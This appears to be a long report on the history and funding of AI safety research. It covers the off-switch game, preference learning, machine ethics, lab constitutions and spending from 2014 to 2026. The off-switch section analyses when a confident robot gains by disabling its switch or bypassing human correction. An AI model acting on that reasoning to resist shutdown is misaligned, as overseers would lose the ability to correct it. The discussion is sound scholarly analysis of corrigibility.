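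Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. If the human considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth 1. But the robot then concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51, so she gains about 4 overall by giving up 0.02 on her own turn. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

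A robot that expects people to act only for immediate reward will misread people who are trying to teach it. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach beat efficient ones on every measure. The robot did best when it expected the human to be fairly competent but imperfect.

Games in which two players hold different information are usually very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker and |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so 100 states of the world and 20 possible preferences give 2,000. The robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about the human's preferences, θ, rather than the whole history of play. The reduced problem was still too hard to solve in most realistic cases. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman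 Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) introduced a method that reduces the computation by a further exponential factor and does not assume that the human is perfectly rational.

The 2016 paper passes the people test and the funding test, though FLI was one of several sponsors. The others included DARPA and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley that year. The paper is slightly weaker on novelty, because Alan Fern and colleagues had published a model in 2014 of an assistant that infers a user's hidden goal. However, they treated the user as part of the environment, so the user in their model has no reason to teach the assistant.

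Russell calls the larger aim "provably beneficial" AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Such a proof applies only to people who fit the model, which assumes that the human knows what she wants and never changes her mind. The best joint strategy also requires the human and the robot to coordinate in advance, which the researchers admitted was infeasible in reality. The framework is still useful for analysing how robots and people should cooperate, but chatbot developers do not generally give their systems an explicit list of everything a user might want with a probability for each.

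### The off-switch game

The best-known result of this work concerns the shutdown problem, which came from friendly AI research. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague instead made the robot uncertain about its own objective.

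The robot is considering an action that has value U to the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The human knows whether U is positive, but the robot can only estimate the probability that it is.

In this example, U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The table gives the average result of each choice, first with a human who never errs and then with one who makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time.

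| Robot's choice | Human never errs | Human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6 |

With a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. The human allows the action when U is positive and stops it otherwise, so deferring yields max(U, 0). That is at least U and at least 0 in every case, so its average is at least as high as both of theirs:

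E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. The benefit comes entirely from the human's decision depending on U. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring in this example would average half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

In this example, deferring is worth 6 − 14e if the human errs at a rate of e, so its value stays above zero until e reaches about 43 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgment. If β is 5, she allows the good action 88 per cent of the time and the bad one 2 per cent, and deferring is worth about 5.1.

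They also derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ measures how sharply the chance of permission rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgment increase the incentive. Confidence reduces it when people may overrule the robot wrongly.

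The main objection, which follows from this formula, is that a robot that is certain has no reason to defer. If it is sure that U is +10, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses 1 point on average by deferring to one who errs 10 per cent of the time. The same can happen without complete certainty. If the only possible values are still +10 and −20, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot does better to bypass her once it is more than 18/19 (about 95 per cent) sure that U is +10.

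A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident will also not let people switch it off, and they need the switch most when the robot is wrong.

Russell and his co-authors answered in the paper that even a robot that knew exactly what someone wanted could still benefit from being stopped, because the person might know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't. They also told designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is useless. Both answers are reasonable, but designers still have the hard problem of making the robot's confidence reliable before they can rely on its off switch.

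The proof also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that with other sources, a robot might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky has raised the related problem of "fully updated deference", in which a system that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to let them correct it.

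*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps the central result of the earlier work. In its game, the human sends the robot information about her preferences, and the robot estimates her utilities with a machine learning model. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities, though uncertainty may not be enough by itself. The practical advice is to avoid learning models that ignore uncertainty.

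The off-switch paper passes the funding and people tests, with FLI again one of several sponsors. It passes the novelty test only for its solution, because friendly AI researchers had already raised the problem. Another paper on the list of grant results, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, showed that some learning methods can be interrupted during training and still find the policy that would be best for their reward function without interruptions. Beneficial AI money supported two different approaches to the problem. The acknowledgements do not show whether either paper would have appeared without that money, and Open Philanthropy did not name the projects that it thought depended on the grants.

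### Learning from human preferences

Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley when FLI gave him $50,000 to study "counterfactual human oversight". He wanted a system to behave as its human operator would have made it behave if involved in the decision. He told FLI in an interview that people cannot spend hours evaluating each decision that a machine makes in a second, so they should choose the decisions where their feedback would reduce uncertainty most (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*). For instance, if a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert for the first time, an evaluator could ask the owner whether the alert was welcome, and the phone could learn from the answer.

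The following year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents on video games and simulated robots without giving them the usual score. Their method has three processes, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and learns to get more reward according to a second neural network, the reward model.
2. People watch pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long, and say which they prefer, if either.
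3. The researchers adjust the reward model to predict those choices.

To turn choices into rewards, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the rewards for two clips total 3 and 2, for example, the probability that a person chooses the first is 73 per cent. If people keep choosing the second, training changes the rewards. The method also allows for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

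With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on most of the simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. One agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

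The experiments also produced a small example of a safety failure. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. The agent was following a reward model that captured only part of what people wanted. Feedback throughout training let people correct such errors.

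The method resembles Christiano's grant proposal. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and the reward model predicted their preferences for the rest. The researchers also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, much as Christiano had suggested in the interview, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

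Personal connections to the programme are easy to find. Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Jan Leike also had a connection, having co-written a 2016 paper that FLI lists among the results of its grants. Owain Evans, who held an FLI grant for learning the preferences of inconsistent people, and FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna both commented on drafts.

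The work by Christiano and colleagues fails the funding test. They thanked OpenAI and DeepMind for their support and did not mention the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI lists no publication by Christiano among its grant results, though that list is a selection and stops in 2016.

The method in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was not new. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained agents from human feedback in 2009. The 2017 paper advanced the method by scaling it up. Akrour's robots had four degrees of freedom, whereas the new ones had dozens, and the agents now learned with deep neural networks.

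Christiano and colleagues also wrote that their method could count as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can communicate only by stating preferences. This connects the method to Russell's grant in theory, but it is weak evidence that the method came from the grant's work, because they built on the earlier feedback experiments.

The method then spread from games to language models. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year. Ouyang had held a 2015 FLI grant for software that works out what a user means, a problem that also proved central to making a chatbot usable.

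The success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it hard to classify. It reduces unintended harm, but it also makes a better product, so companies had good reason to develop it even without a safety programme. Some critics think it did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. In a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended the work against the view that it had done harm overall.

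Preference learning also depends on people being able to recognise good behaviour, and the rest of Christiano's 2015 project dealt with cases where they can't. He told Kumar that people could use a weaker AI system to help them evaluate a stronger one, then use the stronger one to help train the next. He worried that the systems might drift away from human values, as a large organisation may pursue goals that none of its members would choose. The problem of supervising AI systems whose behaviour people can't judge unaided is now called scalable oversight, and it has no general solution.

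### Moral judgment from Conitzer's grant to laboratory constitutions

Conitzer's project at Duke University continued machine ethics with newer tools. His team planned to find out which considerations affect people's moral judgments, then use game theory and social choice theory to weigh them against one another. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists a paper from the project, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, among the results of its grants. It also lists a workshop where the team defended its bottom-up approach alongside a speaker who wanted to program a theory of moral dialogue. According to FLI, the two groups found their views complementary.

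In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2018), Rachel Freedman, Conitzer and colleagues later applied the approach to kidney exchanges, which match patients with living donors. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients and used the answers to set priority weights. In simulations, the exact weights mattered little beyond the order in which they ranked patients. Like MedEthEx, the Andersons' medical adviser, the system dealt with one narrow kind of decision that people could check.

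Delphi was much broader. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in 2021 with a paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained a language model on 1.7 million examples of moral judgments, and it could comment on almost any situation a user typed in. Human raters agreed with about 92 per cent of its answers on test cases. Like the Andersons, its makers took inspiration from John Rawls.

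Members of the public soon found answers that were biased or absurd. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues made the more fundamental objection that the average opinion of paid annotators is not a moral standard. They thought a machine that gives verdicts will seem to have moral authority even if its makers only want to describe what people believe. Muehlhauser and Helm's older worry about accidental features of the training examples also applies.

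Delphi does not descend from Conitzer's grant by any of the three tests. A different group built it with other funding, and the idea of learning ethics from cases dates back at least to MedEthEx. Delphi is better evidence that language researchers had come to treat machine ethics as an ordinary subject and had their own reasons to study it.

The closest thing to machine ethics in wide use today is the documents that AI laboratories write to describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, so that a user cannot override certain rules. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to produce and rank training examples. The constitution gives reasons for most of its principles and relies more on the model's judgment than on fixed rules. A model trained this way can cite a principle to justify what it does,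 as the Andersons wanted an explicit ethical agent to do.

Anthropic's training method grew out of preference learning, so the documents are not technical descendants of machine ethics, despite the resemblance. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of the human judgments about harmful answers with judgments by an AI that consulted a list of written principles. Christiano's line of work therefore contributed more to the technique than Conitzer's.

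The constitution also differs from Russell on why an AI should accept correction. In the off-switch game, a robot accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and does not want that priority to depend on how unsure Claude is of its own judgment. In principle, this avoids the problem of a robot that resists shutdown because it is overconfident. But training may not instil this priority, whereas the off-switch result is a theorem about an idealised robot.

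### Human flourishing as the aim of alignment

Some recent proposals would have alignment aim at human flourishing, meaning a good life as a whole, rather than at what a user asks for or prefers. For example, if a student asks a chatbot to write every essay for a course, a system designed to satisfy the student's immediate preference will write them, while one designed to support the student's flourishing may offer to teach the subject instead, since the student presumably enrolled to learn.

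Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues turned this aim into a test in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). They asked 28 language models 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, including health, relationships, finances, character and faith. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Scores of 90 and 40, for example, average 65 but have a geometric mean of 60. The best model scored 72 out of 100, and the researchers concluded that no model was good enough in every area.

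Anthropic's 2026 constitution treats users' long-term flourishing as one consideration among several. It tells Claude to weigh this alongside their immediate interests and not to encourage unhealthy dependence. It also warns against paternalism and moralising, so the student with the essays would probably still have considerable say.

The strongest criticism of the flourishing test is that people disagree about what a good life is. Iason Gabriel of DeepMind argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for principles that people with different moral views could fairly accept, rather than try to identify the one true morality. By that standard, the test's choice of areas is already controversial. A religious user may think faith should be one of them, while an atheist may not want a chatbot's score to depend on it.

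Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with part of the case for flourishing. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they argue that preferences are a poor summary of what people value, partly because people often form them on the spot. But their remedy is for an AI system to follow standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. An AI tutor and an AI tax adviser would then have different duties, and neither would need a complete theory of the good life.

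Yudkowsky wanted researchers to postpone this same question in 2004, when he called arguments about what a friendly AI should want a distraction. His advice is less convincing for chatbots that already give personal advice to very many people, because their developers have to choose some standard now. Flattery and emotional dependence are also unintended harms, so research on preventing them can be technical safety work. But a model could score perfectly on a flourishing test and still resist being switched off, since none of the test's seven areas covers whether people can correct it.

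## Spending totals from 2014 to 2026

Spending on AI safety grew from $1.75 million in 2014 to roughly half a billion dollars in 2025, so the positive programmes did not deprive the field of money. It is harder to tell how much of the growth went to technical work. Since late 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, has been giving money on a far larger scale than FLI ever did, mostly for purposes other than AI safety. There is little sign that this money would otherwise have paid for safety research, but the Foundation competes with safety funders for experienced staff.

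### The first four years

Farquhar estimated for AI Impacts that the AI safety field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford did almost all the work, in roughly equal amounts. MIRI did technical research, while FHI mostly studied strategy. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had a safety programme.

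Farquhar's figures for MIRI and for the FLI grants allow a rough breakdown of 2016:

| Part of the field | Spending in 2016 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.75 million | 27% |
| FLI's technical grants | $1.25 million | 19% |
| FLI's other grants, including the strategy centre | $1.04 million | 16% |
| Everything else, including companies and the rest of the Oxford institute | $2.52 million | 38% |

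MIRI and FLI's technical grantees together account for about 46 per cent. The technical share was higher, because the last row includes safety researchers at companies. Farquhar assumed that each of them cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, so a full year's work by DeepMind's three or four would have cost around $1 million. Most of them joined too late to add that much in 2016.

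Strategy budgets grew by only about 20 per cent that year, while the budget of the whole field doubled. Farquhar worried that non-technical work was falling behind, perhaps because it is harder to say what training it requires. The technical share therefore did not fall, and probably rose, in the first years of beneficial AI, even though FLI's agenda gave considerable space to economics and law.

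FLI's grants paid for about $2.3 million of work in 2016, equal to 70 per cent of the increase in total spending over 2015. This is the clearest sign in the totals that a beneficial AI programme broadened the field. However, the figure is an upper limit on FLI's effect, because Open Philanthropy thought some of the projects would have gone ahead anyway.

### Why the totals can't reveal dilution

Farquhar included a project if its members described it as AI safety or if people in the field told him it was. To detect dilution, he would also have had to ask whether each project addressed a safety problem.

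Spending totals don't show what kind of research the money paid for. If a field's annual spending rises from $10 million to $20 million, the extra $10 million might pay for research on how to oversee AI systems, or for opinion surveys about chatbots by researchers who call their work AI safety.

Relabelling can also raise the total. Farquhar left out mainstream verification research, which would count if researchers called it AI safety.

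Estimates of AI safety spending depend partly on whether they include organisations such as the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better. The centre spent $920,000 in 2015, equal to 28 per cent of Farquhar's total for the whole field. He counted only part of the budget of any organisation that worked partly on safety, but he thought the centre might account for more than 10 per cent of spending in 2017. Its supporters could argue that clearer thinking helps future safety researchers, while a sceptic would say that a tenth of the safety budget was going to something else.

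### From tens of millions to hundreds

Estimates for the next few years are patchy. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put spending by effective altruists on AI safety at about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for work to reduce the risk from AI. By 2022 Open Philanthropy alone was giving about $73 million a year. Company spending is harder to estimate because few companies publish their safety budgets. Multiplying guesses about team sizes by the likely cost of each employee gives about $32 million for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture combined in 2023, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million.

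The most detailed recent figures are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs an open platform for charitable grants and is itself one of the funders. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
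| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
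| Sum | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The sum for 2025 is 86 times Farquhar's total for 2016, but Farquhar counted money when researchers spent it, while Manifund counts grants when funders make them. Farquhar assumed, for instance, that FLI's grantees spent none of their money in 2015, 37 per cent of it in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety. Farquhar's method would assign only part of that grant to 2025.

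Farquhar also included safety researchers at companies, whereas Manifund covers only funders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams, so total spending is higher than the sum in the table.

### Overlap between funders

Some of the money in the table appears twice because funders give to each other. For 2026, the overlaps that can be traced are:

- Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving with his wife Cari Tuna, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Coefficient's own figure may or may not include this.
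- He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors share a panel of evaluators.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, is spending most of its last $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons. Manifund counts this money again under the fund's successor.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund's platform by 1 November.
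- BlueDot expects to give $11 million, and some of its money comes from Coefficient.

Even if all of this is double counting, it comes to about $51 million, less than 3 per cent of the expected total. Longview may add more double counting, because it mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and those donors could also appear elsewhere in the table.

A bigger problem is that some budgets cover more than AI. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Its $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Macroscopic plans to give at most $100 million this year across all its areas, which include animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million of its 2025 money to organisations that work on AI.

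Removing the whole $85 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's other causes and the small overlaps for 2025 would leave about $470 million. That is probably too low, because some of the $85 million went to AI and Coefficient's public database omits several large grants. Manifund found no entry there for a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, or for a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety group. The Redwood grant is about ten times what FLI recommended for all 37 of its 2015 projects.

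### How much of it is technical

Nobody has published the share of the whole field's spending that went to technical work. Coefficient said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training and recruiting people. Its technical spending was therefore at most $351 million, and it could have been much lower because fieldbuilding includes introductory courses on AI policy as well as courses on interpretability.

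It is clearer what some smaller funders support. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million in 2025 for 27 research projects on AI safety. Astralis mainly supports governance, international cooperation and the growth of safety organisations in Asia and Europe. Macroscopic is interested in misuse of AI, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. Work on cooperation between AI systems may produce technical safety methods, but much of the rest will not.

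FLI's grants for 2025 were also mixed. It made eight, worth $7.08 million in total, including $1.95 million for IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI, and $1 million for the media company HITRECORD. Excluding those two, the technical share is at most 58 per cent, which would require every other recipient to have done only technical work. The largest grant, $2.3 million, went to a centre for AI risk management and alignment, whose name suggests a mixture of technical and other work.

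The table leaves out some funding for technical research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has pooled more than £27 million from companies, charities and others. NVIDIA has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents. DARPA and the NSF's AI Forge programme funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness, in awards of about $1.5 million each. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three other funders offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact.

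Even with growth on this scale, a particular problem can receive little dedicated funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, and had paid another $75,000 in prizes by the end of September 2026. Other funders also support corrigibility research, but a student who wants to work on it may find that most of the new money is for other subjects.

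### The OpenAI Foundation's budget

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its nonprofit received a stake in the company worth $130 billion at the time, according to Inside Philanthropy. That is more than the assets of the Gates Foundation. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. It has not published a deadline or a breakdown of the money between the two.

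Bret Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, set a nearer target in March 2026. The Foundation, whose board he chairs, expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. Its main announcements with published amounts are:

| Purpose | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Community nonprofits, first fund | $50 million | September 2025 |
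| Life sciences, including Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | April 2026 |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | June 2026 |
| Public data for health research | More than $125 million | September 2026 |
| Community nonprofits, second fund | $50 million | October 2026 |

The health data programme described in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) brings the two life science items to at least $225 million. In the first community fund, 208 organisations shared $40.5 million and a smaller group received the other $9.5 million, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The second fund supports 163 nonprofits. They are free to choose any AI tool or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

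According to Manifund, by late September the Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million, approved agreements for more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. Its $1 billion target counts approved agreements, so it can meet the target before it has paid out most of the money. Funders may also fail to pay what they announce. The Navigation Fund, another charity, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had provided the money.

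The resilience programme is the part closest to AI safety. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, divides it into four areas: protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Only model safety is clearly technical safety work. It includes independent testing and research on keeping AI systems truthful, reliable and under human control. Better indoor air filters, for example, would reduce the harm from a pandemic designed with AI but would not change how the AI behaves.

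The $130 million for resilience is 13 per cent of the planned $1 billion. As an illustration, an equal split among the four areas would give model safety $32.5 million, or about 3 per cent of the $1 billion. The real figure is unknown and could be much higher or lower, because the Foundation had not published a list of these grants as of 1 November. Manifund expects the Foundation to give $250 million for AI safety in 2026, but appears to base that on the whole resilience programme. If so, the table of safety funders contains a clear example of dilution, since some of the money listed as safety funding would pay for pandemic defence and studies of children.

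### Public-interest funds and donors with mixed aims

Two other large funds aim to make AI serve the public. Current AI, which began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, announced $400 million in initial commitments. Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. Both figures are launch pledges, not payments. The funds cover subjects such as open data, democracy, education and work, so little of their money is likely to go to technical safety.

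Supporters of "beneficial AI" programmes include foundations that already gave money to education, culture or democracy. If one of these foundations had not joined Humanity AI, it would more plausibly have funded another project in those areas than research on AI systems that resist shutdown.

Jaan Tallinn's funding is a better test of displacement because he pays for both kinds of work, so a dollar he gives to an AI health project could have gone to safety. He is funding $34.1 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. His priorities include restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, but he also wants examples of "the positive use of AI", including health technology and tools that assist human intelligence.

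The amounts seem small so far. The fund planned a separate round of $2 million to $4 million for human self-enhancement and empowerment, and had not published the results by 1 November. Even $4 million would be only 6 per cent of the $63 million it recommended in the main round. Some grants in the main round may also support positive uses, but its three tracks (Main, Freedom and Fairness) do not separate these grants from safety work.

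Schmidt Sciences also funds both safety research and beneficial AI. Most of its AI money supports beneficial AI in a broad sense or faster progress in AI, and the $10 million for safety research in 2025 was a small part of its work. Manifund expects that amount to double in 2026. The broader programme has therefore not prevented safety funding from growing, though a funder that cared only about safety would have spent more on it.

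### Would the money otherwise have gone to safety?

The nonprofit's old accounts are the best evidence that the OpenAI Foundation's money is additional. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The nonprofit's tax form for 2024 lists $7.6 million in grants, for purposes including AI safety and research on basic income. Even if all of that had gone to safety, the new programmes could have displaced only $7.6 million a year. The resilience programme should more than replace that amount if even a tenth of its money goes to model safety.

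The main objection is that the Foundation might have spent the whole $1 billion on model safety if its board had still held the early OpenAI team's view. Zaremba wrote that the team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving technical alignment, and that the Foundation now considers this "only one part of the puzzle". Spending $1 billion on model safety would have matched what Coefficient planned to spend on all catastrophic risks in 2026.

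The Foundation could also afford to do both. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains that it is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out 5 per cent of their assets each year. On $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion. The Foundation is spending $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent, although it may not be able to sell its shares quickly. The limit on its spending is how much the board chooses to spend, so its health grants do not use up money that it would otherwise need for safety.

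Displacement could happen indirectly if other donors saw the Foundation's plans and decided that safety no longer needed their money. The 2026 figures show no sign of this. Every funder with a figure for both years expects to give more in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round came to $63 million after an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Those donors might have given more without the Foundation, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

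The case for displacement is stronger for staff than for money. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety grants, or about $13 million of expected giving per person. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people in its AI resilience programme, or about $83 million per person. It has to hire, and people who can judge safety proposals are scarce. In August 2026 the Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs. By November 15 vacancies remained, including two in AI resilience, one of which was for an officer to handle model safety grants.

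Two hires show why each move should be checked separately. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient, the largest safety funder, to run the Foundation's life sciences programme. Taylor noted that he had overseen more than $500 million in grants for science and health, so he had not been working on AI safety. Michael Belinsky's move is more likely to have displaced safety work. He led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences until he left for the Foundation in July 2026. By November Schmidt had not named a successor or announced the results of its three safety competitions for the year, two of which it had expected to decide by summer. His departure may have contributed to the delay, but the field could still gain if he now funds model safety with a larger budget.

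Paul Christiano has also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. A board seat need not take him away from research, and it gives someone with a long record in technical safety a say over a very large budget. The Foundation still gives safety little attention in its public announcements. Of the ten headlines it listed in autumn 2026, seven were about uses of AI in areas such as health, farming and city government, and three were about recruitment and board members. None of the ten announced a grant for model safety. Headlines are weak evidence of what the staff work on, but students and donors who are new to the subject will see them first.

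Small safety projects still struggle to find money. In 2026 a new grant round called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but it funded only 33, at an average of about $30,000 each. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, less than 0.2 per cent of what the OpenAI Foundation planned to commit in a year. Any of the larger safety funders could also have paid for them, so the shortage has more to do with how funders find and judge small projects than with money that went to health or community programmes.

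## Reviews of AI for good projects

The OpenAI Foundation's health and community grants are recent examples of AI for good. Several groups of researchers have catalogued such projects. The catalogues could help show whether the projects also produce technical safety work, but the largest catalogues have no category for it. Their contents suggest that most projects apply existing methods to a social problem, and that few test the results in the field for long.

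### How AI for good grew

Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *Together for AI for Good*, traced the AI for Good summit to a conviction that AI could help with problems such as hunger, disease and climate change. She heads the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which has run the summit since 2017. She put the AI for Good community at more than 60,000 members in 180 countries. Richardson (2026), in *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, reported that about 4,000 people attended the 2026 summit. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push for* (2026) gave a figure of 12,000, but that covers a whole week of events, including a separate UN forum on digital development.

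Technology companies have their own programmes. The Living Library, which publishes a directory of such initiatives, gives the example of Microsoft. The company makes charitable grants, has released open satellite imagery through AI for Earth and offers nonprofits special licences for its cloud services.

University researchers usually call the field "AI for social good". *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) covers 43 contributions to three early venues. Eight of the contributions dealt with health. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021) describes how one team divides the work with partner organisations. The team's members know statistics, modelling and engineering, and they rely on the partners to define a good outcome, supply data and use the result.

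### What the catalogues contain

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, identified seven design factors from 27 projects. In 2021 members of the same Oxford group published a database of 108 projects, sorted by the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals. They searched academic databases, patent filings, press releases and older project lists, and included a project only if it had been used in the field for at least six months, with documented benefits and little or no evidence of harm. Health was the most common goal, and climate action was fourth, with 28 projects.

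The consultancy McKinsey built a library of about 160 ways to use AI for social good. Monique Tuin of McKinsey reported that about a third had some deployment, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020).

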